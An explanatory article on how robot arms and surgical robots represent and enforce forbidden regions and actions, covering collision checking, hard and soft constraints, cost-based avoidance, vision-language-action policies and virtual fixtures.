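# Prohibited regions and forbidden actions in robot manipulation planning

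## How robot arms plan, and what it takes to forbid something

Manipulation planning means working out how a robot arm should move to grasp, carry and place things. Most instructions to an arm specify what it should achieve, but some specify what it must not do. For example, a surgical tool must stay out of an artery, a factory arm must not swing into the space where a person stands, and a kitchen robot must not pick up a knife by the blade. Each prohibition needs a form that a computer can check, and some part of the robot has to check it. The way the arm gets from an instruction to a movement determines which forms are available and who or what does the checking.

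A robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by motor-driven joints, mostly hinges. The end-effector is the gripper, hand or tool at the far end that does the work. Lynch and Park (2016), in *Modern Robotics*, define a robot's configuration as a specification of the position of every point on it. Because the links are rigid, a short list of numbers is enough to specify the configuration, with one number per joint for an ordinary arm. The configuration space is the set of all such lists. An arm with seven hinges has a seven-dimensional configuration space, and a single point in it fixes the position of the whole arm, including the elbow. The workspace is the set of positions and orientations that the end-effector can reach.

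The difference between the two spaces matters when someone wants to forbid something. A gripper has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation. An arm with seven joints has one more than it needs to place the gripper, so it can usually hold the gripper still while its elbow swings from side to side. A rule that restricts only the gripper therefore doesn't prevent the elbow from knocking over nearby objects.

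### From instruction to motors

Suppose a robot arm is at a kitchen table. A mug of hot coffee is on the table between a wine glass and a knife. A person sitting opposite asks the robot to hand over the mug.

A conventional system first turns the request into a task plan, a sequence of discrete steps such as moving to the mug, grasping it, carrying it across and letting go. The planner finds this sequence using facts that are either true or false (the gripper is empty, the mug is on the table) and a model of each action. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robots whose behaviour people can check, describes the standard form of this model. It lists the action's preconditions, which must hold before the action can begin, along with the facts the action makes true and the facts it makes false. Grasping the mug requires an empty gripper and makes "holding the mug" true,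 which is a precondition for carrying it. The planner searches for a chain of actions that ends with the goal facts true.

Such a plan still has values to fill in. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) calls it a skeleton, whose free parameters are the arm's configurations, the grasp, the resting places of objects and the paths between them. Sometimes no values work, and the sequence of actions itself must change. In the paper's example, a pot has to go on a stove burner that a kettle already occupies, so the robot must move the kettle first. Similarly, if the wine glass on the kitchen table blocks every good grasp of the mug, a planner of this type will pick up the glass and put it somewhere else, unless something forbids that.

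The motion plan then fills in the paths. Garrett and colleagues define the problem by a configuration space Q, a starting configuration, a set of goal configurations and a constraint F, which equals 1 for acceptable configurations and 0 for all others. A solution is a continuous path from the start to a goal along which F is always 1. In the simplest case, F tests for collisions, and the configurations that fail form the obstacle region, as LaValle (2020) calls it in *Configuration Space Obstacles*. F changes during a task. Once the gripper has closed on the mug, the mug moves with the hand, so the collision test has to cover it too.

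A path is purely geometric. Adding times to it gives a trajectory, which the controller turns into forces and torques at the joints. Most controllers use feedback from sensors that measure the joint angles, and correct the difference between the measured and intended angles. Feedback is necessary because, as Lynch and Park point out, the equations of motion leave out friction, elasticity and the play in the gears.

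A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces the middle of this chain with one neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motion commands. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes these models as sharing a backbone that encodes the scene and the instruction, and an action head that maps this encoding to commands. Developers train the whole pipeline jointly, whereas *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that in the older approach engineers design perception, planning and control separately.

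Systems that use a VLA often keep the two ends of the chain. The VLA's commands are typically target joint positions or small displacements of the hand, and an ordinary controller still converts them into torques. At the other end, a separate model may do the task planning. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a Google model that plans multi-step tasks and then passes motor execution to a VLA. Google's newest VLA is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents as its most capable. F disappears, however, because the network does not output a complete path for inspection before the arm moves, and it has no line of code where an engineer could forbid a region. *Weights or Skills?* makes the stronger claim that nobody can edit or audit what such a model has learned once training is over.

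### The same task as a goal, a reward and a list of prohibitions

The shortest way to specify the handover is to state only the goal, that the person holds the mug. Quartey observes that a final-state goal captures the destination but not every constraint on the behaviour along the way. This goal is met even if half the coffee has spilled and the wine glass is broken. A motion planner normally adds its own collision test, which keeps the arm from bumping into the glass but not from grasping it to clear a path.

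One fix is to add conditions to the goal, so that the person must have the mug, the mug must be full, and the glass must be intact and in its original place. This rules out damage that lasts until the end, but it doesn't rule out actions that leave no trace in the final state, such as dragging a knife past someone's fingers and then putting it back.

A reward-based specification gives the robot a score to maximize. Suppose a successful handover earns 100 points, each second subtracts 1 point and a broken glass subtracts 50. Going around the glass takes four seconds longer than reaching past it, and reaching past it carries a 5 percent chance of breaking it. The detour loses 4 points for the extra time and the shortcut loses an average of 2.5 for the risk of breakage, so the robot takes the shortcut. Raising the breakage penalty to 100 increases the shortcut's average loss to 5 points, so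 the robot takes the detour. If the risk is then 3 percent, the average loss is 3 points and the robot takes the shortcut again. The designer never stated how much risk to the glass was acceptable; the two penalties and the detour's extra time determined it.

Learning the reward from people's judgements instead of writing it by hand does not remove the difficulty. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this approach error-prone because safety constraints are hard to communicate alongside performance when they are sparse, conditional or seldom come up. For example, the rule "don't let go until she has hold of it" is conditional and matters for about half a second during a handover.

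The third version keeps the goal and adds prohibitions. The person must still end up holding the mug, but on the way neither the arm nor the mug may come within five centimetres of the glass, the fingers may not touch the knife or the mug's handle (the person will need the handle), the mug must stay level, and the gripper may not open until the person has a grip. *CompCPZ* (2026), a system that translates instructions into geometry, has a similar grammar, with separate primitives for goals ("near" an object), obstacles ("avoid" an object) and properties ("keep" something level). If the planner treats these rules as absolute, it cannot break one to save time. However, somebody has to think of each rule, and this list does not protect a phone lying behind the mug.

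### Volumes, surface parts and rules

The three kinds of prohibition in manipulation restrict where the arm may move, what it may touch or grasp, and which actions it may perform and in what order. Each kind needs a different data structure.

A prohibition on movement is a volume. Let V be the forbidden region, here a cylinder around the wine glass with a five-centimetre margin, and let R(q) be the space that the arm and anything in its grip occupy in configuration q. The condition is that R(q) and V have no point in common, for every q on the path:

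R(q) ∩ V = ∅

This is a test on single configurations, so it fits directly into F.

The mug's handle needs something finer. The robot has to touch the mug, so a padded volume around the whole mug would rule out every grasp. A volume around the handle alone would also turn away fingers that merely pass close to it. What the prohibition concerns is contact, and the natural representation is a marked part of the object's surface. If C(g) is the set of points that the fingers touch in grasp g, and S is the forbidden part of the surface, the condition is

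C(g) ∩ S = ∅

The marked part moves and turns with the mug. To mark it, the robot needs to know where the handle is on the mug, as well as where the mug is on the table. *ConGraspXL* (2026), a method for generating robot hand motions, works with contact regions of this sort, though its example is the opposite case, a tool that the hand may touch only by the handle.

Letting go of the mug defeats both representations. Opening the gripper is right once the person has a grip and wrong an instant earlier, with the arm in exactly the same configuration and the fingers on exactly the same points. The two cases differ only in a fact about the world (the person holds the mug), so the prohibition has to be a logical rule over facts and time. Quartey uses linear temporal logic, a notation that adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false statements. In that notation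 the rule reads

(¬open) U held

The formula requires that the gripper not open until the person holds the mug, and that the person eventually hold it. A similar formula, "Eventually the person holds the mug, and at that point or later the gripper opens", sounds like the same requirement but does not forbid earlier openings. A robot that drops the mug, picks it up and then hands it over properly has satisfied it. Quartey makes the same point with a robot that must visit a kitchen and then a fridge, since requiring that order does not forbid the reverse order.

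Some prohibitions belong to more than one of these kinds. "Do not tilt the mug" limits orientation, which a planner can test one configuration at a time, much as it tests a forbidden volume. But the rule applies only while there is coffee in the mug, which is a logical fact. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) puts limits on tilt in their own class, alongside spatial relations (no candle below a balloon) and manner of movement (more caution when holding a knife). A rule about order can also be split into simpler constraints. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) has a robot stack coloured blocks in a prescribed order and gives it one constraint per stage, naming the next block to grasp. This works when something outside the constraint keeps track of the stage.

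### Hard and soft constraints

Any of these prohibitions can be absolute or negotiable. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write a constraint as a function c that must not exceed zero. For the wine glass, c could be five centimetres minus the distance between robot and glass. The paper distinguishes three levels of strictness.

A hard constraint requires c ≤ 0 at every time step, so the planner rejects any plan that comes within 4.9 centimetres, however good it is otherwise. A probabilistic constraint requires c ≤ 0 with at least some probability p at each step. If p is 99 percent and errors are independent from step to step, a robot would complete a 100-step movement without a breach only 37 percent of the time. A soft constraint permits c ≤ ε for some positive slack ε and adds a penalty that grows with the slack. Brunke and colleagues also classify a limit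 on the expected total of c over a whole run as soft, which is the form that constrained Markov decision processes use. One robot often has constraints of different levels. Limits on motor commands are typically hard, while limits on where the robot may be can be soft.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, and recommends soft constraints for preferences and for violations from which the robot can recover. By that standard, keeping hot coffee away from a person's lap calls for a hard constraint, while keeping a tidy distance from the sugar bowl does not. Hard constraints need accurate models, make the robot conservative, and can leave it with no permitted action. If a mug stands three centimetres from a glass, for example, a five-centimetre margin around the glass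 rules out every grasp. The robot must then refuse the task, ask what to do, or use a hybrid that the review also describes, in which the constraint is hard while a solution exists and becomes soft, with a penalty, when none does. The hybrid seems reasonable for a wine glass, but for a person's hand it would relax the rule in the very situation the rule was written for.

"Hard" describes how the planner or controller treats the condition. It is not a promise about the glass.

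### Stating, grounding, planning, executing

A prohibition can fail at any of four steps: someone has to state it, the robot has to link its words to the scene, a planner has to produce a plan that complies with it, and the arm has to carry out that plan.

A prohibition can fail because nobody stated it, as with the phone. *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026), a system that learns manipulation from human demonstrations, tries to fill such gaps by having a language model propose constraints for risks the user didn't mention, such as spilling, dripping and contamination. A rule can also be stated wrongly, like the formula above that allows a dropped mug. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in manipulation, describes how rules that are too loose allow plans that follow the wording but violate the intent. It also describes how several sensible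 rules can contradict one another once translated into logic, so that no plan satisfies them all.

Grounding links a word such as "blade" to the matching points in the camera image or the 3D scene. In *Beyond the End-Effector*, a language model writes several short descriptions of each object, from a bare noun to a longer phrase, and a segmentation model outlines the object in every camera view. The software then projects the outlined pixels into space, matches the resulting points across views, fits a box around them, and adds a margin. Any of these steps can pick the wrong object or get its extent wrong. A region that is too small leaves part of the object unprotected, and one that is too large stops the robot. In *From Words to Safety* (2025), a study of mobile robots, a baseline marked too much of the image as "tree" and closed off safe passages. Missing an object altogether is worse,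 because many planners treat any fact missing from their list as false and would plan as if a knife hidden under a napkin were not there. Quartey warns that failing to detect a book is no evidence that there is no book.

Planning can fail even with the right rule and the right region. The planner may treat the prohibition as soft and trade it off against other goals. It may also check a path only at intervals and miss something as thin as a blade. Kim and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a plan satisfies an if-then rule because the "if" never comes true. For example, every plan satisfies "If a hand is near the knife, stop" if the planner's model of the kitchen contains no hands. Quartey's formulation covers all these failures. A plan that is correct by construction is correct relative to its specification, its grounding and its model of the actions, but execution may not follow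 the model.

The last step is execution, which can depart from the plan. The mug may slip in the grip, the person may reach out early, or the arm may lag behind its trajectory. Contact makes execution harder because a robot cannot control both motion and force in the same direction. If it controls the position, the mug and the hand holding it determine the force. Kim and colleagues write that a formally verified plan does not imply safe contact. Safety filters, which adjust commands shortly before the motors receive them, are designed largely for this step.

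In a conventional system, an engineer can often tell afterwards which step failed, because the steps leave behind a rule, a labelled region, a path and a log of joint angles to inspect. *From Words to Safety* could report robots that got stuck because perception was over-cautious separately from robots that got stuck because the safety filter kept overriding them. A VLA leaves much less to inspect. If its gripper closes on the blade after the instruction "avoid the knife", the word "avoid" may have had no effect on the output, or the network may have misjudged the blade's position by two centimetres, and the movement looks the same either way. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change the wording or the scene and see whether the movement changes.

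## Motion planners: forbidden volumes as rejected paths and as costs

People mark out forbidden volumes in centimetres, but a motion planner searches through joint angles, so something has to translate one into the other. The method goes back to work at MIT around 1980. Lozano-Perez, in *Spatial Planning*, reduced a moving object to a single point in configuration space. The obstacles around the object then become regions that the point must not enter. Lozano-Perez (1987), in *A Simple Motion-Planning Algorithm for General Robot Manipulators*, applied the idea to jointed arms, where the configuration-space obstacle is the set of all joint positions at which some part of the arm would collide. With V again for the forbidden region and R(q) for the space that the arm occupies, the set is

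C = {q : R(q) ∩ V ≠ ∅}

For an arm with one joint, this set is a range of angles. Suppose a straight link 60 cm long and 10 cm wide turns on a pivot. A wine glass with a radius of 4 cm stands 40 cm from the pivot, and the link must stay at least 2 cm away from it. The link's centre line has to stay at least 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 cm from the centre of the glass. When the link points θ degrees to one side of the glass, that distance is 40 sin θ, which is less than 11 cm for any θ under 16 degrees. The forbidden range is therefore 32 degrees wide, and the link has to go the long way round to get from one side of the glass to the other.

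With two joints, the forbidden range for the second depends on the angle of the first, because the second link's pivot moves when the first link turns. Lozano-Perez's algorithm steps through the first joint's angles (every 2 degrees in one example) and computes the second joint's forbidden ranges at each step. A range ends where the link just touches the obstacle, with a corner of one meeting an edge of the other. The algorithm repeats this procedure for further joints. Each step stands for a small range of first-joint angles, and a second-joint angle counts as forbidden if it causes a collision anywhere in that range. This conservative approximation can close off a narrow gap, but it can't mark a colliding configuration as free.

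The map can be very large. At 3-degree steps each joint has 120 values, so the map for a seven-joint arm must hold the last joint's forbidden ranges for up to 120⁶ (about 3 trillion) combinations of the other six. Lozano-Perez avoided much of this work by skipping every combination in which an earlier link already collides, and planned a path for all six joints of a Puma industrial arm in about three minutes on a 1980s workstation.

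### Rejecting points and edges

Planners for arms with many joints usually test one configuration at a time instead of using the map. *Motion Planning in Higher Dimensions*, a chapter of a University of Illinois robotics textbook, calls this test Feasible(q). It returns the same yes-or-no answer as the constraint F, and a planner may run it thousands or millions of times.

A sampling planner builds a path out of these answers. *cuRoboV2-Fast* (Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield, 2026) describes the newest version of cuRobo, an Nvidia planner that runs on a graphics processor. The planner first tries a straight line through configuration space. If that is not enough, it grows two trees of reachable configurations, one from the start and one from the goal. To extend a tree, it picks a random configuration, finds the nearest one already in the tree, and proposes a short edge from there towards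 the random one. It then checks configurations along the edge for joint-limit violations and for collisions with the surroundings or the arm itself. If they all pass, it adds the end of the edge to the tree. If the edge runs into something partway, it keeps only the part before the obstacle. Once the two trees meet, the edges connecting the start to the goal form a path.

Feasible also rejects any configuration that enters a forbidden region, so the region acts as a hard constraint. A failed search does not prove that no permitted path exists, because the planner stops after a preset number of rounds or stored configurations. Planning is now fast enough to repeat whenever a region changes. Sundaralingam and colleagues report an average of 4.4 milliseconds for a complete plan with a 3 kg load, including smoothing and timing.

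### Boxes, spheres, meshes and distance fields

The software needs a shape for both R(q) and V to test whether they overlap. Boxes are the simplest to define. Meshes, surfaces made of small triangles, follow an object's outline more closely but take longer to test. Many planners cover each link of the robot with overlapping spheres, because a sphere has the same shape from every angle and checking it for overlap requires only one distance.

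That distance can come from a signed distance field, a 3D grid that stores how far each point is from the nearest surface, with positive values outside objects and negative values inside. If d is the field, xᵢ(q) the centre of the robot's i-th sphere, rᵢ its radius and m the margin, the arm is clear when

d(xᵢ(q)) ≥ rᵢ + m for every i

A sphere with a 5 cm radius whose centre is 6 cm from the nearest surface touches nothing, but it violates a 2 cm margin. Checking each sphere takes one lookup, however cluttered the scene is.

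In *cuRoboV2*, Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield (2026) combine depth-camera images, boxes and meshes in one distance field. At each point, the software uses the distance to the nearest surface the camera has seen or to the nearest shape a user has entered, whichever is smaller. A user can therefore forbid a region of empty air by entering a box there, and the planner will treat the box as a solid object. They write that a grid spacing of 5 mm is enough for a robot whose shape is represented by spheres of 1 to 5 cm.

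The camera data is less dependable. Points that no camera has observed count as free space, as does the space beyond a thin band behind a visible surface, because a depth camera sees only the front of objects. A knife hidden behind the mug is therefore treated as free space until somebody enters a shape for it. Very thin surfaces can also fall between the points at which the software samples its data. Camera observations lose weight over time so that the map can keep up with moving objects. With the paper's example factor of 0.99 per frame, an observation loses half its weight after 69 frames without a new sighting. Despite these gaps, Sundaralingam and colleagues report that the field detects up to 99 percent of collisions, which is good for a camera-based map.

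Commercial software lets a user do that by hand. PickNik's user guide *Keepout Zones and Saving/Loading Planning Scene* describes keep-out zones as 3D boxes that the robot may not enter. The user sets the size and orientation with sliders, types in the position, and can later drag, rotate or delete the box on screen. Since the user places the box, they also have to move it when the glass moves. Users can save a scene to a file and reload it, but PickNik warns that loading overwrites the current scene. Any zone added since the last save is then lost, and the planner can again plan paths through that space.

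Keep-out boxes can also protect less than their name suggests. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *graspit-py*, provide a Python interface to GraspIt!, a simulator for robot hands, and let users enter boxes for fixtures that the hand must avoid. For a box centred at k with half-widths h, the software rejects a grasp if some vertex v of the hand's mesh satisfies

|vⱼ − kⱼ| < hⱼ in all three coordinates j

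The test checks only the mesh's vertices, which are the corners of its triangles, and not the surface between them. If two neighbouring vertices on a finger are 3 cm apart, a post 1 cm wide can pass through the finger between them while every vertex is outside the box. The test also covers only the hand's final position, so a hand that sweeps through the box on its way to the object can still pass the test. The planner reruns each grasp with small errors in the hand's starting position, but it doesn't repeat the box test for those reruns. Enwerem and colleagues acknowledge these limits. The limits are reasonable for a tool that compares grasps in simulation, but keeping a real hand out of a forbidden volume requires a separate check of the whole movement.

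### Between two checks

The same problem occurs along a path that a planner checks only at intervals. Testing every point would take infinitely many calls to the collision checker (LaValle, 2020, *Checking a Path Segment*), so in practice programmers often choose a fixed step size by experiment.

How much a step can miss depends on the size of the obstacle. Seen from above, let the gripper be a disc with a radius of 5 cm. With the same glass and the same 2 cm margin, the gripper's centre must stay outside a circle of radius 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 cm around the glass. Suppose the planner checks the path every 4 cm, and two neighbouring checks both fall exactly on the circle. Both pass. The straight line between them cuts across the inside of the circle, and at its midpoint the distance to the centre of the glass is

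√(11² − 2²) ≈ 10.8 cm

The path has gone about 0.2 cm into the forbidden circle without any check failing. The glass is safe here because the margin is larger than the error. Checking every 2 cm would reduce the error to about 0.05 cm. Alternatively, the planner could keep the 4 cm steps and test against a circle of 11.2 cm.

Thin objects are more dangerous. If a fingertip with a radius of 0.5 cm must not touch a knife blade 0.2 cm thick, and nobody has added a margin, the forbidden strip is only 1.2 cm across. If the planner checks the path every 4 cm, two consecutive checks can fall on opposite sides of the strip, and the planner then accepts a path that takes the fingertip straight through the blade.

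LaValle also describes a method that rules out collisions between checks. If the robot is at least d away from any obstacle, and no point on it travels more than d before the next check, it can't have collided in between. The permitted step therefore depends on which joint moves. With 4 cm of clearance, a base joint 80 cm from the fingertips may turn by 4/80 of a radian, or about 3 degrees, while a wrist joint 15 cm from the fingertips may turn by about 15 degrees. When several joints move at once, the distances each could move the fingertips must add up to less than 4 cm. LaValle notes that some applications don't use such methods, because they are harder to program and often slower.

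Current planners partly adopt the idea. cuRoboV2 steps along the trajectory by signed distance to approximate the volume the arm sweeps between timesteps, but the final test in cuRoboV2-Fast still samples the trajectory at a chosen resolution. Such a planner enforces a hard constraint only at the points it checks, so the margin has to cover the motion between them.

### When the forbidden volume is a cost

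A path made of random edges is jagged, so planners usually smooth it, and during smoothing they can treat the prohibition as a cost. Sundaralingam and colleagues define collision avoidance as a hard constraint in cuRoboV2, but their optimizer improves a trajectory through small steps that lower a total score, and a yes-or-no test does not show which direction to step. The software therefore turns collisions into a cost and adds it to the costs for the other limits. cuRoboV2-Fast then checks the finished trajectory for collisions and rejects it if it fails, however low its score.

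Other methods rely on the cost alone. In a classic example, Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, made the arm move as if through a field of forces, in which the goal attracts the end-effector and obstacles repel the parts of the arm. The field comes from an artificial potential energy. If x is the end-effector's position, x_g the goal, ρ the distance to the obstacle and ρ₀ the distance at which repulsion begins, then

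U = ½k|x − x_g|² + ½η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)²

The second term applies only when ρ is less than ρ₀, and the constants k and η set the strengths of attraction and repulsion. The force on the arm points in the direction that U falls fastest. The calculation is fast enough to run inside the control loop, which ran 225 times a second on Khatib's hardware. He demonstrated the method on a Puma arm with moving obstacles.

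The repulsive term grows without limit as ρ approaches zero, so no finite attraction can pull the arm through the surface. Real motors have limited force, so Khatib ties the choice of ρ₀ to the arm's speed and its ability to brake. The main weakness is that the arm can get stuck. Suppose a wide cereal box stands between the gripper and its goal, which is 40 cm beyond the box's front face. Let k = 1, η = 11,250 and ρ₀ = 10 cm. When the gripper is 5 cm from the box, the attraction is 1 × (5 + 40) = 45 units, and the repulsion is 11,250 × (1/5 − 1/10) / 5² = 45 units in the opposite direction, so the gripper stops. If something nudges it sideways, the attraction pulls it back into line, because the flat face pushes only straight outwards. This point is a local minimum of U. Khatib writes that such minima can stop a robot before it reaches its goal, and he recommends pairing the method with a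 higher-level planner that supplies intermediate targets.

A robot stuck in front of a box has failed at its task but has not broken the rule. If the repulsion has a finite maximum, however, the robot can enter the forbidden volume. *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early system for turning spoken-style warnings into maps, used finite repulsion. It gave GPT-4 instructions such as "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase". The language model wrote Python code that called an object detector to find the drawer handle and the vase, then filled in two grids of 100 × 100 × 100 cells. The target map marked where the gripper should go, and the avoidance map marked the surroundings of the vase. The software normalized the maps and added them with a weight of 2 for the target and 1 for avoidance. A greedy search then picked a gripper path with the best values, and the robot replanned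 five times a second.

With those weights, attraction can outweigh avoidance. If both maps run from 0 to 1 and avoidance is subtracted, a cell in the middle of the avoidance region with a target value of 0.9 scores 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. A clear cell further from the target, with a value of 0.3, scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The search therefore ranks the cell next to the vase higher than the clear one.

In tests on a real robot, VoxPoser succeeded in nine of ten attempts at a task that combined moving and avoiding, and in eight of ten when people disturbed the scene. A comparison system whose language model could only choose from a list of ready-made movements failed every time. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the real-world errors to perception, not to the maps. Their planner considered only the gripper's path, so the avoidance map did nothing to keep the robot's elbow away from the vase.

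A small grid shows when it pays a planner to cross. The robot has to get from S to G, moving up, down, left or right, and X marks forbidden cells:

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  X  X  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  X  X  .  .  .  .
S  .  .  .  X  X  .  .  .  G
```

The direct path covers 10 cells, 2 of them forbidden, and the detour along the top row covers 16. Each cell costs 1, and each forbidden cell costs an extra p. The direct path costs 10 + 2p and the detour costs 16, so the planner crosses the forbidden region unless p is more than 3.

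| Extra cost per forbidden cell | Direct path | Detour | Cheaper path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 16 | Direct |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | Direct |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | Tie |
| 4 | 18 | 16 | Detour |

The threshold is the extra length of the detour divided by the number of forbidden cells on the direct path, so it changes with the scene. If somebody puts down a tray that lengthens the detour to 20 cells, the threshold rises from 3 to 5, and a penalty of 4 is no longer enough to protect the region. If the region is only one cell thick, the threshold for the original detour doubles to 6. Thin objects such as blades therefore add the least penalty to a path that crosses them, unless the designer gives them a thicker margin or a higher penalty. Penalties in reinforcement learning involve the same kind of trade-off.

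A very large p makes the planner take any detour that exists, but a penalty still differs from a hard constraint when there is no detour. If X filled all of the fifth and sixth columns, a planner with a hard constraint would report that it found no path. A planner with a penalty of a million would return the direct path, at a cost of 2,000,010, and the robot would follow that path unless another part of the software checked the cost.

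More recent systems often keep the cost and add a hard test. In *Beyond the End-Effector*, a vision-language model sets limits on what the gripper may do while another part of the arm pushes something. The optimizer adds each measured violation of these limits to the score as a cost. It also discards any waypoint where a violation exceeds a tolerance, so no choice of weights can make it accept an excessive violation. The system succeeded in 78 percent of trials under such limits, compared with 33 percent for a baseline. Some of that gain came from its ability to choose which part of the arm makes contact, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the hard test.

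### What a policy learns from safe paths

Planners like cuRobo need to know where everything is. A VLA has only camera images to go on, so it would be convenient if it could learn to avoid obstacles by copying a planner. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, tested this in simulation. (SafeLIBERO is a different benchmark, which other researchers built.)

LIBERO-Safety has 75 tasks in five groups. They cover grasping objects by a safe part, working with people, avoiding clutter on a table, avoiding human hands that are holding things, and refusing dangerous instructions. Each group has five tasks at each of three difficulty levels. The rules include "the robot must not touch the perfume bottle" and a limit on the force the gripper may apply to a hand. Any violation ends the attempt and counts as a failure.

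To produce training data, a person specified a few key positions for each task, such as the one just before a grasp and the grasp itself. The original cuRobo planner then computed paths between them under the hard constraint that the volume of the robot and anything it carried must never overlap an obstacle. Cui and colleagues generated 500 candidate paths for each of 40 tasks, from the two easier levels of the four physical groups. People screened the results and kept 19,664 of the 20,000 as collision-free demonstrations. The training data excluded the hardest level, which was reserved for testing on unfamiliar situations.

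They then trained eight models to imitate the demonstrations. The best overall was π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. In the hardest version of the hand-avoidance tasks, the simulated hands held unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar postures. Cui and colleagues also ran cuRobo on these tasks, giving it exact geometry from the simulator.

| System | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| cuRobo with exact geometry | 87.0% | 0.0% |
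| π0.5, 500 demonstrations per task | 51.3% | 10.0% |
| π0.5, 50 demonstrations per task | 48.9% | 12.7% |

Part of this gap comes from perception. cuRobo received the exact position and shape of every hand, while π0.5 had to estimate them from images. A planner with a camera-based map would also make mistakes. The simulation also leaves out hardware delays and the unpredictability of real people. Still, training only on collision-free paths did not produce a collision-free policy.

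The planner's guarantee comes from testing each new path, and a demonstration contains only a path that passed. Imitation training rewards a model for producing movements close to the demonstrated ones. It usually treats a 1 cm error towards a hand the same as a 1 cm error away from it, although only the first can cause a collision. The training data doesn't mark the boundary either. Cui and colleagues note that it consists of safe demonstrations, without the near misses and collisions that would show which deviations matter.

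Small errors are enough to cause contact. If the demonstrated paths pass a hand with 2 cm to spare, and the policy's sideways error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm, about one pass in 44 will touch the hand. Errors can also accumulate, because a robot that has drifted off a demonstrated path may be in a position that no demonstration covered. A planner would run its collision test again there and could return no path, while the policy outputs another movement without any check.

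π0.5 did learn something about obstacles. When Cui and colleagues removed all the obstacles from a table task, it moved straight to its target instead of repeating the curved paths from training, which suggests that it had connected the detours with the objects that made them necessary. The connection was not reliable, though. In another set of table tasks, rearranging the objects raised the collision rate from 2.7 to 6.3 percent.

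Training on ten times as many demonstrations reduced the collision rate in the hardest hand-avoidance tasks only slightly, from 12.7 to 10.0 percent. This is a difference of about four attempts in 150 (five tasks, with ten trials each in three training runs).

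## Surgical robots: virtual walls around tissue

In many surgical robots, the surgeon holds the tool, or a handle that controls it, and decides where to cut and when to stop. The software only keeps the tool out of forbidden regions. Because the surgeon keeps track of the goal, these regions may be the only part of the task that anyone has to specify for the robot.

Louis Rosenberg developed this arrangement, which he called virtual fixtures, at a US Air Force laboratory in the early 1990s. Operators wore an exoskeleton that controlled two robot arms, and simulated barriers and guides helped them with the task. Virtual fixtures are usually compared to a ruler, which helps people draw a line faster and straighter than they could freehand. A virtual ruler can also extend into a patient's body, where nobody could place a real one. Surgical engineers sometimes call virtual fixtures active constraints.

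*Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation* (Abbott, Marayong and Okamura, 2007) divides virtual fixtures into two kinds. A guidance fixture helps the operator move the tool along a desired path or surface. A forbidden-region fixture has no effect until the tool reaches the region, and then resists or blocks entry.

Guidance hinders operators who want to make a movement its designer did not anticipate. Abbott and colleagues describe an experiment in which people traced a curve with a robot that guided them with varying firmness. Guidance made them more accurate as long as they stayed on the curve. When they had to leave it to reach a target or go around a circular area, firmer guidance made them much slower and slightly less accurate, because they had to push against it. A forbidden region leaves all movement outside it free, so its designer doesn't need to predict the surgeon's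 path.

### Refusing motion and pushing back

How a robot enforces a forbidden region depends on how it responds to a push. Admittance-type robots have heavy or highly geared joints that a hand can't move directly. A sensor measures the force on the tool, the software converts it into a velocity, and the motors produce that velocity. At the boundary of a forbidden region, the software removes the part of the velocity pointing into the region and keeps the part along the surface.

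Suppose the robot moves at 2 mm per second for each newton of force the surgeon applies. With the tool touching the boundary, the surgeon pushes with 6 N along it and 8 N into it. The tool slides along the boundary at 12 mm per second and doesn't cross it. Pushing harder in the same direction only makes the tool slide faster.

This is a hard constraint on the command, but the tool can still cross the boundary if the robot bends or its momentum carries it further. Abbott and colleagues ran a test with eight users on a one-joint robot, with a spring between the motor and the tool to imitate this bending. Shifting the wall to allow for the robot's momentum and the behaviour of the user's hand was effective in keeping the tool out.

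Impedance-type robots are light and have little friction, so a hand can move them freely. The software measures the tool's position and commands a force. At each step it calculates how far the tool has entered the region. If the depth x is greater than zero, the motors push outwards with a force

F = Kx

where K is the stiffness of the wall. This resembles Khatib's repulsive field, except that the force starts at the surface instead of some distance before it. If a surgeon pushes with 10 N against a wall with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, the tool comes to rest where the two forces balance, at a depth of 10/2,000 = 0.005 m, or 5 mm. The wall can't push back at all until the tool is already inside, so it is a soft constraint, and the surgeon pays the penalty in effort.

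The designer could move the wall out by 5 mm, so that a 10 N push ends at the true boundary. But then a 2 N push, which enters the wall by only 1 mm, would stop 4 mm short of the boundary, and the surgeon would have to press harder to reach tissue that the rule allows them to cut.

### How stiff the wall can be

A stiffer wall would reduce the penetration, but a digital controller limits how stiff the wall can be. The controller reads the position, calculates a force and holds it until the next reading, a time T later, so the force lags behind the position by an average of T/2. If the tool moves at speed v, a wall of stiffness K pushes back too weakly by an average of KvT/2 on the way in and too strongly by the same amount on the way out. The wall therefore returns more energy than the surgeon put into it, and the tool may start to vibrate against it.

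Physical damping in the robot removes energy. If the damping coefficient is b, it opposes the motion with a force bv in both directions. This is enough to cancel the lag when bv exceeds KvT/2, which gives the condition

b > KT/2

A device that meets this condition is passive, meaning it never gives out more energy than its user has put in. *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound*, by Roberts, Moore and Colgate, rigorously proves the general version of the bound, which covers other kinds of virtual environment, and gives a simpler expression for it.

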